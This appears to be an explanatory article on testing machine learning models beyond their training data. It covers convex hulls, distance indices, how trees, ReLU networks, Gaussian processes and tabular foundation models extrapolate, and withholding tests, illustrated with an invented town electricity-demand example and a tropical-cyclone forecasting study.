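# Testing machine learning models outside the range of their training data with synthetic data and weight noise

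## What it means to test a model where it has no training data

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a day's temperature or a patient's blood tests, with the output observed for it. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs come close to the observed ones. The trained function returns an output for any input in the right format, including inputs unlike all of the examples. For instance, a model of electricity demand trained on mild days will also return a figure for a heatwave, and that figure doesn't show how little data supports it.

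Testers usually check a model's outputs against observations, so a model is hard to check where there are none. Testers have three main ways around this. They can withhold part of the real data from training, generate synthetic inputs for the missing ranges, or add random noise to a neural network's weights and measure how far its accuracy falls. How much a good result shows depends on what the training data lacked, and in what sense.

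### A town's electricity demand

An invented example makes the terms concrete. Suppose that a town's electricity demand depends on the outdoor temperature t alone, by the formula

D(t) = 100 + 0.1(t − 15)²

with t in °C and demand in arbitrary units. Demand is lowest, at 100, on a 15 °C day. It rises with heating on colder days and with cooling on warmer ones, and reaches 122.5 at both 0 °C and 30 °C. The model has training temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 30 °C, and someone asks it about a day at 40 °C. The true value there is 100 + 0.1 × 25² = 162.5, well above any demand in the training data. In a real town nobody would have the formula, and so nobody could mark the model's answer.

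### Support, range and convex hull

The support of the training data is the set of inputs that the process generating the data can produce. The training range is the region of inputs that the collected data cover, which may be smaller. If the town's readings came from a climate chamber that never goes above 30 °C, 40 °C lies outside the support. If they came from a few mild years of outdoor weather, 40 °C may well be within the support but not yet recorded.

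Statisticians use both the support and the range to define extrapolation. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, describe a definition under which a point requires extrapolation if it lies outside the support. They say this may be too restrictive in practice, since a flexible model also has trouble inside the support wherever a finite sample left few points or none. They cite weather forecasting, where models that learn from data handle record-breaking events less well than physical models do. The range is more useful because a tester can compute it from the data but can only argue about the support. An input is in range if it falls in the region that the training data cover and out of range otherwise, and extrapolation means predicting for an input that is out of range.

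Many papers instead use the convex hull as the boundary, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, gives the standard construction, in which the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In the demand example, 12 °C is in the hull because it equals 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 30, but no choice of weights gives 40 °C. Ord uses a separate term, hyperpolation, for predictions in a direction in which the training data never varied. If the electricity price was the same on every training day, a prediction for a different price would be hyperpolation.

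An input can be out of range in three ways, some easier to notice than others. The most obvious is a value above the largest or below the smallest in the training data, like the 40 °C day.

A gap is harder to spot. Delete the town's readings between 12 and 18 °C, and a 15 °C day still lies between observed values, and inside the hull, with no reading within three degrees of it. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on mixtures of environmental exposures, makes the same observation about hulls in general and adds that analysts usually find predictions in such regions more palatable than those beyond the hull. The example shows why. A straight line across the gap gives 100.9 at 15 °C against a true value of 100, because data on both sides pin the curve down. At 40 °C there is data on one side only. (The comfort rests on the curve being smooth. If demand spiked at exactly 15 °C, the remaining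 readings would give no hint of it.)

Extrapolation is hardest to notice when each value is familiar but the combination is new. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, imagine a clinical model whose training patients are between 25 and 60 years old, while the Hispanic patients among them are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient is within the training range on each variable but outside the convex hull of the training data. To see why, suppose ethnicity is coded as 1 for Hispanic and 0 otherwise. A weighted average of training patients can have an ethnicity value of exactly 1 only if all the weight is on Hispanic patients, so the average age cannot exceed 40.

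Chemists have long dealt with these cases because regulators ask them to state the range in which they can use a model to predict a compound's properties from its structure. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) compares the common checks. Checking each variable's minimum and maximum ignores gaps in the data and correlations between variables. Checking against the convex hull catches combinations of values outside the data's outer boundary but misses gaps inside it. Estimating how densely the data fill each region detects those gaps.

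### What a held-out test set measures

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on a held-out test set, which comes from the same source as the training data but is used only for scoring. The test error is the average loss (squared error, for example) over these points. As the test set grows, this average approaches the expected loss under the distribution that produced the data. The expected loss weights each region of inputs by how often the source produces it, so regions the source never produces have no effect on the result.

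Two functions that agree on the support therefore get the same test error, however much they differ elsewhere. For example, one function might follow D(t) everywhere, while another follows it up to 30 °C and then stays flat at 122.5. Both have zero error on any held-out set from 0 to 30 °C, and more readings from the same source would not change that. At 40 °C, the first function is still correct, but the second is 40 units too low.

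Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learnt from and the data it meets in use. Engelke and colleagues point out that the statistical guarantees behind machine learning typically require that there be no such shift. Suppose that after some years 5 per cent of the town's days reach 40 °C and the rest stay between 0 and 30 °C. The flat function's mean squared error in use is then 0.05 × 40² = 80, compared with 0 on the test set. If summers only brought more days at 28 °C, the developer could reweight the held-out readings to match. Reweighting can't account for days at 40 °C because no held-out readings are near that temperature.

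### Why the hull is a weak warning when there are many variables

Flagging every input outside the convex hull of the training data and trusting the rest works tolerably with one or two variables, although it misses gaps in the data inside the hull. The method breaks down with many variables because almost every new point lies outside the hull.

A point is inside the hull only if it does not lie beyond the data in any direction, and each added variable creates more directions in which it can. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains this in terms of volume, which in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary of a shape. The outermost 5 per cent of the radius contains about 10 per cent of a disc's area, but 99.4 per cent of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. In high dimensions, most points are therefore near the edge, including those that come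 from the same source as the training data.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new points in high-dimensional data almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training set. They cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points scattered uniformly in a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. That threshold is about 50 points for d = 20 and about 11 trillion for d = 100, though these are only orders of magnitude because the theorem concerns the limit of large d. The researchers found much the same pattern in real images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They used a trained image network to represent each picture as 512 numbers, picked some of those numbers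 at random, and counted how many test pictures fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. The share was 90 per cent with 10 of the numbers, 26 per cent with 20, and 1 per cent with 30.

Yet image networks classify such test pictures well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a picture lies inside the hull does not indicate whether a model will generalise to it, and their evidence for this narrow point is strong. But it does not show that networks extrapolate well in the everyday sense, because the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures.

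Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometric argument but disputed the space it was applied to. He used an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it, to compress the 128 values in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifiers' accuracy, and in that smaller space nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) judges that both accounts are probably right. This seems fair, because the same input can lie outside the hull of the raw training data and between neighbours in a compressed version of it.

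When Bonnasse-Gahot represented each image with sixteen numbers, about half of the test images fell inside the hull and half outside. Errors were fairly consistently linked to distance from the nearest training image, but not reliably to whether the image was inside the hull. An image inside the hull but far from any training image was more likely to be misclassified, while one just outside with close neighbours was likely to be classified correctly. He tested small networks on handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, so the result is only suggestive for larger systems.

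### How often models extrapolate on data about people

Tables of facts about people often have 10 to 50 variables, too few to conclude from the high-dimensional result alone whether test records fall outside the training hull. Yousefzadeh and Cao checked three such tables. For each test record, they computed the closest point in the hull, which is the weighted average of training records nearest to it, optionally restricting categories such as occupation to whole values. A distance of zero means that the record is inside the hull.

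In the Adult income dataset, a standard census extract of 32,561 training and 16,281 test records, 52 per cent of the test records lay outside the range of the training data. For 7 per cent, no training record had the same gender, race, country of origin, work class and marital status. In a financial-risk dataset from the company FICO, with 23 variables, 54 per cent were outside. Even among more than a million health records of American veterans with HIV, also with 23 variables, about 15 per cent of the test records were outside. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) use these figures in a follow-up commentary, *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?*, to argue against the view that extrapolation must be trivial because it is so common.

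The figures show that held-out records often lie outside the hull. They are weaker evidence of harm, because the case studies measured where records lie and did not compare a model's errors inside and outside the hull. The held-out records also came from the same source as the training records, so an ordinary test error already includes the model's errors on them. Yousefzadeh and Cao caution that a record outside the hull need not come from a different distribution.

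One of their patients shows why the variable that differs matters as much as the distance. His record lies 189 units from the hull, which is fairly typical for the records outside it. The published values give the same distance if every variable is kept in its raw units. By that calculation, his platelet count (133, against 256 at the nearest point of the hull) accounts for 42 per cent of the squared distance. His creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is about ten times the value at that point (10.9 against 1.1) but accounts for only 0.3 per cent.

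Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, built a distance measure meant to correct for this in models that map the environment from scattered field samples. They divide each variable by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance in the trained model. They then find the distance from the new input to the nearest training point and divide it by the average distance between training points to get an index. In their example, the nearest point is 2.46 away and the average is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. For the town, two training temperatures are on average 10 degrees apart and 40 °C is 10 degrees from the nearest, so the index is 1. A day with a temperature that is common in the record has an index near 0.

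They then tested the index on 972 simulated mapping tasks, where the true value was known everywhere. To set a cut-off, they used the parts of the training data that cross-validation holds out in turn, and calculated the index for each training point by comparing it only with points from other parts. The cut-off was the value that 95 per cent of the training points stayed below. The model's error agreed closely with its cross-validation error below the cut-off and was considerably higher above it. The simulations all used one type of model and smooth artificial targets, but the results are direct evidence that distance from the training data can mark where a held-out score stops applying.

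*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for computing the index, notes that one stray training point nearby lowers the index as much as a dense cluster would. The weighting is also a weakness, because a variable with little effect inside the training range gets a low weight. A large change in that variable then hardly moves the index, even if the variable begins to matter outside that range.

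### Changing the inputs or changing the weights

An input's distance from the training data can show that a prediction has little data behind it, but not how large the error is. To learn more, the tester has to change the data or the model's weights and observe the result.

One way to test the model is to give it an input from the region missing from its training data, such as 40 °C, and compare its output with a reference answer, which is the output the tester treats as correct (here, 162.5). This measures how wrong the model is at that input. The input can be a real reading that the tester withheld from training, or a synthetic one from a procedure such as SMOTE, which makes new points on the lines between neighbouring real points.

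The tester can instead change the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusted. The tester keeps the inputs the same, adds small random numbers to the weights and measures how much the accuracy changes. This shows how much the network's performance depends on the exact values of its weights. If all the scored inputs lie between 0 and 30 °C, the test doesn't measure accuracy at 40 °C. The tester can also run the noisy network at 40 °C, but this measures only how widely its answers scatter there, not how far they are from the correct value, 162.5.

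## How different kinds of model behave beyond their data

Training constrains a model's output only where there are data. Further out, the output depends on the parts that make up the model's function and how those parts continue. Someone who knows the kind of model can therefore often work out roughly what it will return for a 40 °C day before running it.

### Trees and forests

A regression tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 29.5 °C, to sort inputs into a limited number of groups called leaves. For each input, it predicts the average of the training outputs in the same leaf (*Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*, 2022).

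Suppose the town has one reading at every whole degree from 0 to 30 °C, and each leaf holds one reading. If the splits fall halfway between neighbouring readings, the last leaf starts at 29.5 °C and has no upper end. Days at 31, 40 and 60 °C all land in it, and the tree returns 122.5 for each. If the leaves are bigger and the last one holds the readings at 28, 29 and 30 °C, the tree returns their average, 119.7.

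A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the readings. Some resamples miss the 30 °C reading, so a forest of such trees would return about 121. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains that a forest's prediction can never leave the range of the training outputs, because it is a weighted average of them. In the paper's real example, corn yield in Iowa, ordinary linear regression predicted better than a forest, partly because some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data.

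*Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) shows this flat continuation in a random forest that predicts a planet's radius from properties of the planet and its star. When the researchers varied only the star's temperature for one planet, the predicted radius stayed the same at every temperature below 4500 K, including those colder than any star in the training data.

Boosted trees, such as those built by the program XGBoost, add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Their output stays constant beyond the last split on each variable, but the sum can exceed the highest training output when an input combines values that never occurred together. If heat and humidity each added 10 units on separate days, a boosted model may add 20 on a day with both.

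### Networks of ReLU units

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With temperature t as the only input, the unit's output is max(0, wt + b), which is flat on one side of a kink at t = −b/w and a sloping line on the other. A network with one layer of these units takes a weighted sum of their outputs, which gives a chain of straight segments. Past the last kink no unit switches on or off, so the last segment continues forever.

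With more inputs and layers, the segments become regions, each with its own linear formula. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a straight line outwards from the origin (the input whose values are all zero) eventually enters a region it never leaves. This is because there are finitely many regions and each is convex (it has no dents), so the line can't re-enter a region it has left.

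This argument doesn't show how far out the network becomes linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, answer that for an idealised case. Their theorem covers a network with two layers of weights, trained on squared error by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in steps that reduce the loss. The network must also be infinitely wide, start from random weights with a particular scaling, and learn in infinitely small steps. Under these conditions, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, training gives the same result as a simpler method, kernel regression, which the researchers could analyse. For any direction v, as the distance t grows,

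f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v h

where h is a further step outwards and β_v is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β_v at a distance of order 1/ε, so halving the deviation takes about twice the distance.

At the point tv, a unit with weights w and constant b is on if t(w·v) + b is positive, that is, if w·v + b/t is positive. As t grows, b/t shrinks towards zero and w·v alone decides whether the unit is on. The share of units that will still switch on or off at some larger t falls roughly in proportion to 1/t.

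Real networks have finite width and learn in finite steps, so Xu and colleagues also ran experiments with various depths, widths and learning rates. They fitted straight lines to the networks' outputs outside the training range and measured R², the share of the variation in the outputs that a line accounts for. R² was always above 0.99, and the outputs became linear almost immediately outside the training range. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

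The town's demand curve is quadratic, with a slope of 0.2 × (30 − 15) = 3 units per degree at 30 °C. A network that continues at this slope outputs 122.5 + 3 × 10 = 152.5 at 40 °C. If the network's last segment instead joins the curve's values at 25 and 30 °C, the slope is 2.5 and the output is 147.5.

A ReLU network may extrapolate incorrectly even when the true relationship is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that a network in the same idealised regime recovers a linear target if it has enough data and the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one variable never changed in the training data (Ord calls this case hyperpolation) or when some variables always kept the same sign.

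How a network extrapolates depends partly on its building blocks. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks of squaring units extrapolated quadratic targets well, but four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers. A more common change is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If a very large input grows tenfold, the layer's values also grow about tenfold, and the division cancels the growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove for infinitely wide networks that a single layer-normalisation step keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however distant the input. In their small one-variable tests, networks without layer normalisation continued the local trend, while networks with it soon levelled off.

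Ziomek and colleagues also trained models to predict a measure of structural similarity for proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger ones. All the models had an R² between 0.58 and 0.61 on held-out smaller proteins. On the larger proteins, R² was 0.50 for networks with layer normalisation, 0.31 for networks without it and 0.27 for XGBoost. The networks without normalisation made more extreme predictions, which reduced their accuracy. They accept that the trend may continue in other datasets, as it does in the town example, where a prediction that levels off near 122.5 would be worse than one of 152.5.

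### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a model that returns a prediction together with a variance, its stated uncertainty. The user chooses a mean m, often a constant, and a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. Given training inputs X with outputs y, the prediction and variance at a new input x are

prediction = m + k(x, X)(K + τ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + τ²I)⁻¹k(X, x)

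where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, τ² is the variance of the noise in the readings, and I is the identity matrix. Both formulas start from what the user assumed and correct it using the data. The correction depends on k(x, X), the link between the new input and the training inputs.

A common kernel is k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), which fades with distance. With a length-scale ℓ of 2 °C, the correlation between the outputs at 40 and 30 °C is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004. With some noise in the readings, the correction practically vanishes and the prediction returns to m. If m is the training mean, which is 100 + 0.1 × 75 = 107.5 for temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 30 °C, the model returns 107.5. (A length-scale fitted to such a smooth curve would probably be longer, and the return to the mean would then happen further out.)

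The variance grows with distance from the training data, but only up to s². If s equals the standard deviation of the training outputs, 6.7, the 95 per cent interval at 40 °C is 107.5 ± 13.1, or about 94 to 121. The true value, 162.5, is far outside it. The interval is much wider than it is near the data, which is a useful warning, but its width comes from the choice of s and not from any observation near 40 °C.

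Whether a Gaussian process returns to its mean far from the data also depends on its kernel. Ziomek and colleagues use an earlier result that the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network equals the prediction of a Gaussian process whose kernel is fixed by the network's architecture. For plain ReLU networks, this kernel grows with input size instead of fading, so the prediction can grow without limit.

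### Three predictions for the same day

| | At 40 °C | Error | At 50 °C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True demand | 162.5 | – | 222.5 | – |
| Tree: repeats its outermost leaf | 122.5 | 40 | 122.5 | 100 |
| ReLU network: continues the slope at 30 °C | 152.5 | 10 | 182.5 | 40 |
| Gaussian process: returns to the training mean | 107.5 | 55 | 107.5 | 115 |

All three models can score well between 0 and 30 °C. In that range, the tree with one reading per leaf is off by at most about 1.5 units, and a network whose segments join points on the curve 5 degrees apart is off by at most about 0.6. A Gaussian process can also follow a curve this smooth closely. A developer choosing by held-out score would see differences of only a unit or so, although the predictions at 40 °C differ by up to 45 units. Withholding the hottest readings from training would reveal some of this larger difference.

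The order in the table is specific to this curve. If every air conditioner in the town were already at full power at 30 °C, demand might stop rising there, and the tree's prediction would be correct. Choosing between the continuations requires assuming something about the true function.

### Confidence far from the data

A classifier computes a score f_k for each class k and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, e^(f_k) divided by the sum of e^(f_r) over all classes r. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence. Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 1 far from the training data.

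The proof uses the linear regions to show what happens when an input x is multiplied by a growing number α. Once αx stays in one region, the scores are αVx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a are constant. The gap between the highest score and the others then grows in proportion to α, so the highest softmax probability approaches 1. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88 per cent and a gap of 20 gives 99.9999998 per cent. The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two rows of V are identical, since two classes with identical rows could stay tied.

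The researchers tested this by scaling up images of random noise until trained networks reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training the CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise raised the factor to 45.3 but did not remove the effect. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that changing the architecture by adding an extra class of a particular form rules out arbitrarily high confidence.

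Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reported a seemingly opposite result. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs drifted towards a constant, close to the best single answer that could be given without seeing the input. For squared error, this is the training mean. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, which is usually a cautious prediction. They tested image and text networks on eight datasets, with changes such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. To measure the size of each change, they trained a small model to distinguish the new data from the training data. The outputs were generally closer to the constant when the two were easier to tell apart.

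Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the networks' internal signals. The weights respond mainly to patterns found in the training inputs. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants added at each layer, which combine to give something near the best constant answer.

The two findings concern different inputs. In the expression αVx + a, Hein and colleagues let α grow without limit, so αVx eventually outweighs a. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of inputs and kept their overall size within ordinary limits. For those inputs, the part that depends on x shrinks and the constants dominate. If the signal from a noisy image shrinks to a tenth of its usual size, multiplying every pixel by a thousand would make it roughly a hundred times the usual size, and the confidence could approach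 certainty. Pixels have a maximum value, so valid images can't be scaled this way, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to them. Measurements in a table often have no such limit. For example, an income entered in pence instead of pounds is a hundred times too large.

The number of input variables also affects how a ReLU network behaves outside its training data. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that with very many variables, the network's kernel is nearly constant over a wide region around the origin, so a point can be well outside the training data before the linear growth dominates. Kang and colleagues limit their claim to high-dimensional inputs, so it gives no reason to expect a ReLU network to return 107.5 for the town.

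Hein and colleagues found both patterns in their measurements. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on its test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on noise. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images but stayed far above the 0.1 of an even guess across ten classes. When the researchers adjusted the noise images to raise the network's confidence, confidence reached 1.000. Kang and colleagues also found that the drift towards a constant did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network, so the drift is a weak basis for a safety guarantee even though it is common.

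### Transformers and tabular foundation models

Most of these experiments used small fully connected networks or image classifiers from the late 2010s. Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and on tabular foundation models. Tabular foundation models are usually transformers pretrained on a very large number of tables, many of them synthetic. A user supplies the labelled rows of a new table as input, and the model predicts the labels of the remaining rows without changing its weights.

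The best-known family is TabPFN, whose second version behaves much like a tree-based model outside the range of the data it is given. *From Tables to Time* (2025), which applies TabPFN-v2 to forecasting, reports that the predictions stay within or close to the range of the observed outputs even when the real trend leaves it. The paper attributes this to pretraining, in which each table was split at random into rows to learn from and rows to predict. As a result, the outputs to predict nearly always lay within the range of the outputs given.

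*TabPFN* (2025) compares TabPFN with Gaussian processes and reports the same pattern with one input variable. The training inputs ran from −1 to 1, and the test inputs extended to ±4.5, on linear, quadratic, step-shaped and zigzag functions. TabPFN's predictions stayed at roughly the last observed level, whereas the Gaussian process's quickly returned to its assumed mean of zero. If the pattern held for the town, TabPFN would predict about 122.5. Its predictive distribution widened away from the data, more than the Gaussian process's did. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) reports a similar result for classification with one training point per class. TabPFN's confidence fell on the far side of each point, where logistic regression's would rise towards certainty.

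In one test, TabPFN v2.5 followed trends above the range of its training answers much better than v2 did. For *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built tables from school mathematics problems, using a program to compute each answer. They sampled 128 rows per table, trained on the four-fifths with the lowest answers and tested on the rest. The median R² over 100 tables was 0.76 for v2.5 and −1.34 for v2. A negative R² means a worse fit than always predicting the average of the test answers. Always predicting the training maximum gave −1.67, not much worse than v2.

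However, v2.5 rarely predicted the exact value. After rounding to whole numbers, 7.8 per cent of its predictions were correct, against 39.5 per cent when the test rows were a random sample. Using 2,048 rows instead of 128 raised accuracy on the high answers by only 0.4 points. A quadratic polynomial got 38 per cent right, and a program that searches for formulas got 76 per cent. These tables suit formula-fitting methods because the answers contain no noise. They also mainly test high answers, because in 82 per cent of the test rows every main input was inside its own training range.

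Unlike ReLU networks, transformers do not continue in a straight line beyond their training data. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained to predict points on straight lines, with all inputs between 0 and 1. It was accurate in that range but failed sharply between −1 and 0, even though those inputs were no larger in magnitude and all its training functions were linear.

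The broadest recent comparison, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026), tested nine tabular models, including TabPFN v3, on populations that differed from the training data. In one test, models trained on data from other regions predicted whether people in the American South voted. ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest drop when household poverty differed between the training and test data. Models that scored higher on familiar populations also tended to score higher on the new ones. However, many of the new records may still have been within the range of the training data, and the study did not score the out-of-range ones separately.

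## Withholding part of the real data and testing on it

The town has no readings at 40 °C, but it has many between 25 and 30 °C. A tester can set those aside, train a model on the readings from 0 to 25 °C and use it to predict demand on a 30 °C day. That day is outside the new model's training range, and its true demand, 122.5, is on record.

The tree, the ReLU network and the Gaussian process would have clearly different errors on this test. Demand at 25 °C is 110, so the tree returns about 110, which is 12.5 units too low. The ReLU network continues at the slope it has at 25 °C, 2 units per degree, and returns 120, which is 2.5 too low. If the Gaussian process has fallen all the way back to its training mean, it returns 105.8, which is 16.7 too low. The errors rank in the same order as at 40 °C.

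A withholding test is unreliable if the removed readings influence the model, either because the tester used them to choose its settings or because copies remain in the training set. The tester therefore has to choose the settings and train the model from scratch without those readings. They then score the new model on the removed readings and on a held-out sample from the remaining range. The difference between the two scores estimates how much worse the model performs outside the range of its training data.

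### Choosing what to withhold

The simplest choice is to withhold the top or bottom of one variable's range, as in the town. How hard this makes the test depends on how the system behaves at that end. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) compares machine learning models that stand in for slow fluid simulations, and it withholds the top end in two problems. In simulations of a fluid film moved by a spinning wafer, it removes the 15 cases with the fastest rotation. The equations there are linear in the speed of the boundary, so a faster wafer mainly scales up a flow that the training data already contain. In simulations of a wake, it removes the 200 cases with the fastest inflow. Higher speeds change how the wake behaves, so a model can't get the answer by rescaling.

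A linear model is a useful baseline in such a test. *Engression* (2023) proposes a regression method for extrapolation and reports on 31,860 neural networks fitted to real data and scored outside the training support. Its own method was among the best in most settings, but plain linear models often came second. The paper suggests that real relationships may be fairly close to linear outside the training support.

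Leave-one-cluster-out testing is useful when cases differ in many ways at once, because a single variable is then a poor guide to which records to withhold. It sorts the records into groups of similar cases, withholds one group for testing, trains on the rest, and repeats this until every group has been withheld once. The sorting is usually done with k-means, which places k centres among the records, assigns each record to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

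Haycock and Bean (2024) automate this in *stressor*, a package for the statistical language R. The user supplies a table and names the variable to predict. The package forms the groups, refits the model once for each group on all the other rows, and returns a prediction for every row. To keep the groups similar in size, it first makes a larger number of small clusters (by default, 25 for five groups). The same command can run ordinary cross-validation with random groups, so the user can compare the two errors. According to Haycock and Bean's manual, the package can fit up to 18 kinds of regression model or 14 kinds of classifier together, through a Python library called PyCaret. Another function computes each row's distance from the centre of the data, which the user can plot against the errors.

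When the withheld data are chosen by clustering, some clusters lie at the edge of the data and others in the middle. The average error then combines errors from extrapolation with errors from filling gaps, which is easier, so it is safer to report the error for each cluster.

Leave-boundary-out testing withholds the data at the edge of the range and tests the model on it. Garcia and Naets developed it in *Beyond Limits* (2025) for engineers who fit a model to the designs they have tried and then use it to look for better ones, which often lie outside the tried range. The test is meant for choosing among models, including different settings of the same model. Settings that score almost equally in the middle of the data can score very differently at the edge, so the edge is the better place to compare them.

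In the town example, a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 2 °C and another with 10 °C can both closely fit the readings between 3 and 27 °C, and a random split would hardly distinguish them. At 0 and 30 °C, the predictions of the process with the shorter length-scale have already started to return to its mean. The withheld readings at the edges therefore favour the longer length-scale, which also gives the smoother curve.

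Garcia and Naets tested the method on synthetic data and then on four real problems from mechanical, process and materials engineering. Choosing models by their error on the boundary readings consistently improved predictions beyond the training range, compared with a typical split. The chosen models were mostly simpler and somewhat less accurate inside the range. The method also narrowed the gap between models that fit an overall trend and models that predict from nearby points using a kernel like the one above. However, once the tester has used the boundary readings to choose a model, the error on those readings is no longer an independent estimate of how well the model extrapolates. The tester needs another set of withheld points for that estimate.

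The last option is to withhold a range from the middle of the data, which is usually a milder test than withholding a range of the same width at the edge. In the town example, a straight line across the gap from 12 to 18 °C was off by at most 0.9 units. If the hottest six degrees, from 24 to 30 °C, are withheld instead, continuing the slope at 24 °C gives an error of 3.6 units at 30 °C. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports a similar contrast in measurements taken at five evenly spaced settings. Fits to four of the settings missed the fifth by a median of 1.4 to 1.6 standard errors when it was in the middle, and by about 3 when it was at either end. This pattern depends on a smooth relationship, and in arithmetic a gap in the middle can do much more damage.

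### Forecasting the strongest cyclones without examples

One of the most careful withholding tests comes from weather forecasting. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network trained only on weaker storms can forecast the strongest ones. The network, FourCastNet, takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts it six hours later, then repeats the step to forecast several days. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

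Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. The researchers removed every training sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data and excluded roughly the Category 3, 4 and 5 storms. They then tested the network on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5 in ERA5.

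Removing a quarter of the data might have harmed the forecasts regardless of which samples were removed. As a control, the researchers trained another version on a set of the same size, made by removing samples at random but keeping all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights. Including two further versions for separate ocean basins and one trained on all the data, they trained 25 networks, each of which took about a week on four graphics processors.

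The result is clearest for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the full network, and from the control, had its pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, but about a day late. Every forecast from the network trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 for all five days. The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the tropical training data, this network weakened it towards the strengths in its training set. A few of its forecasts reached 970, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

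The control performed about as well as the full network, so the missing storms caused the failure, rather than the smaller dataset. The failure did not show up in the usual scores, since all three versions were similarly accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strong ones.

The network's training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals. These storms get their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from rising moist air, and pressure relates to wind differently in the two types. The training data therefore included each value separately but not their combination, as with the 50-year-old patient in Yousefzadeh and Cao's clinical example.

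Training on strong storms from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed only the strong cyclones of the Western Pacific, the network still forecast that the test storms there would intensify, with pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 storms it did about as well as the full network. The network trained without strong North Atlantic storms also showed some skill in the North Atlantic. Both were still worse overall than the full network, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to train on. Removing an event from one place may therefore not be enough for a withholding test, since close equivalents may remain elsewhere in the data.

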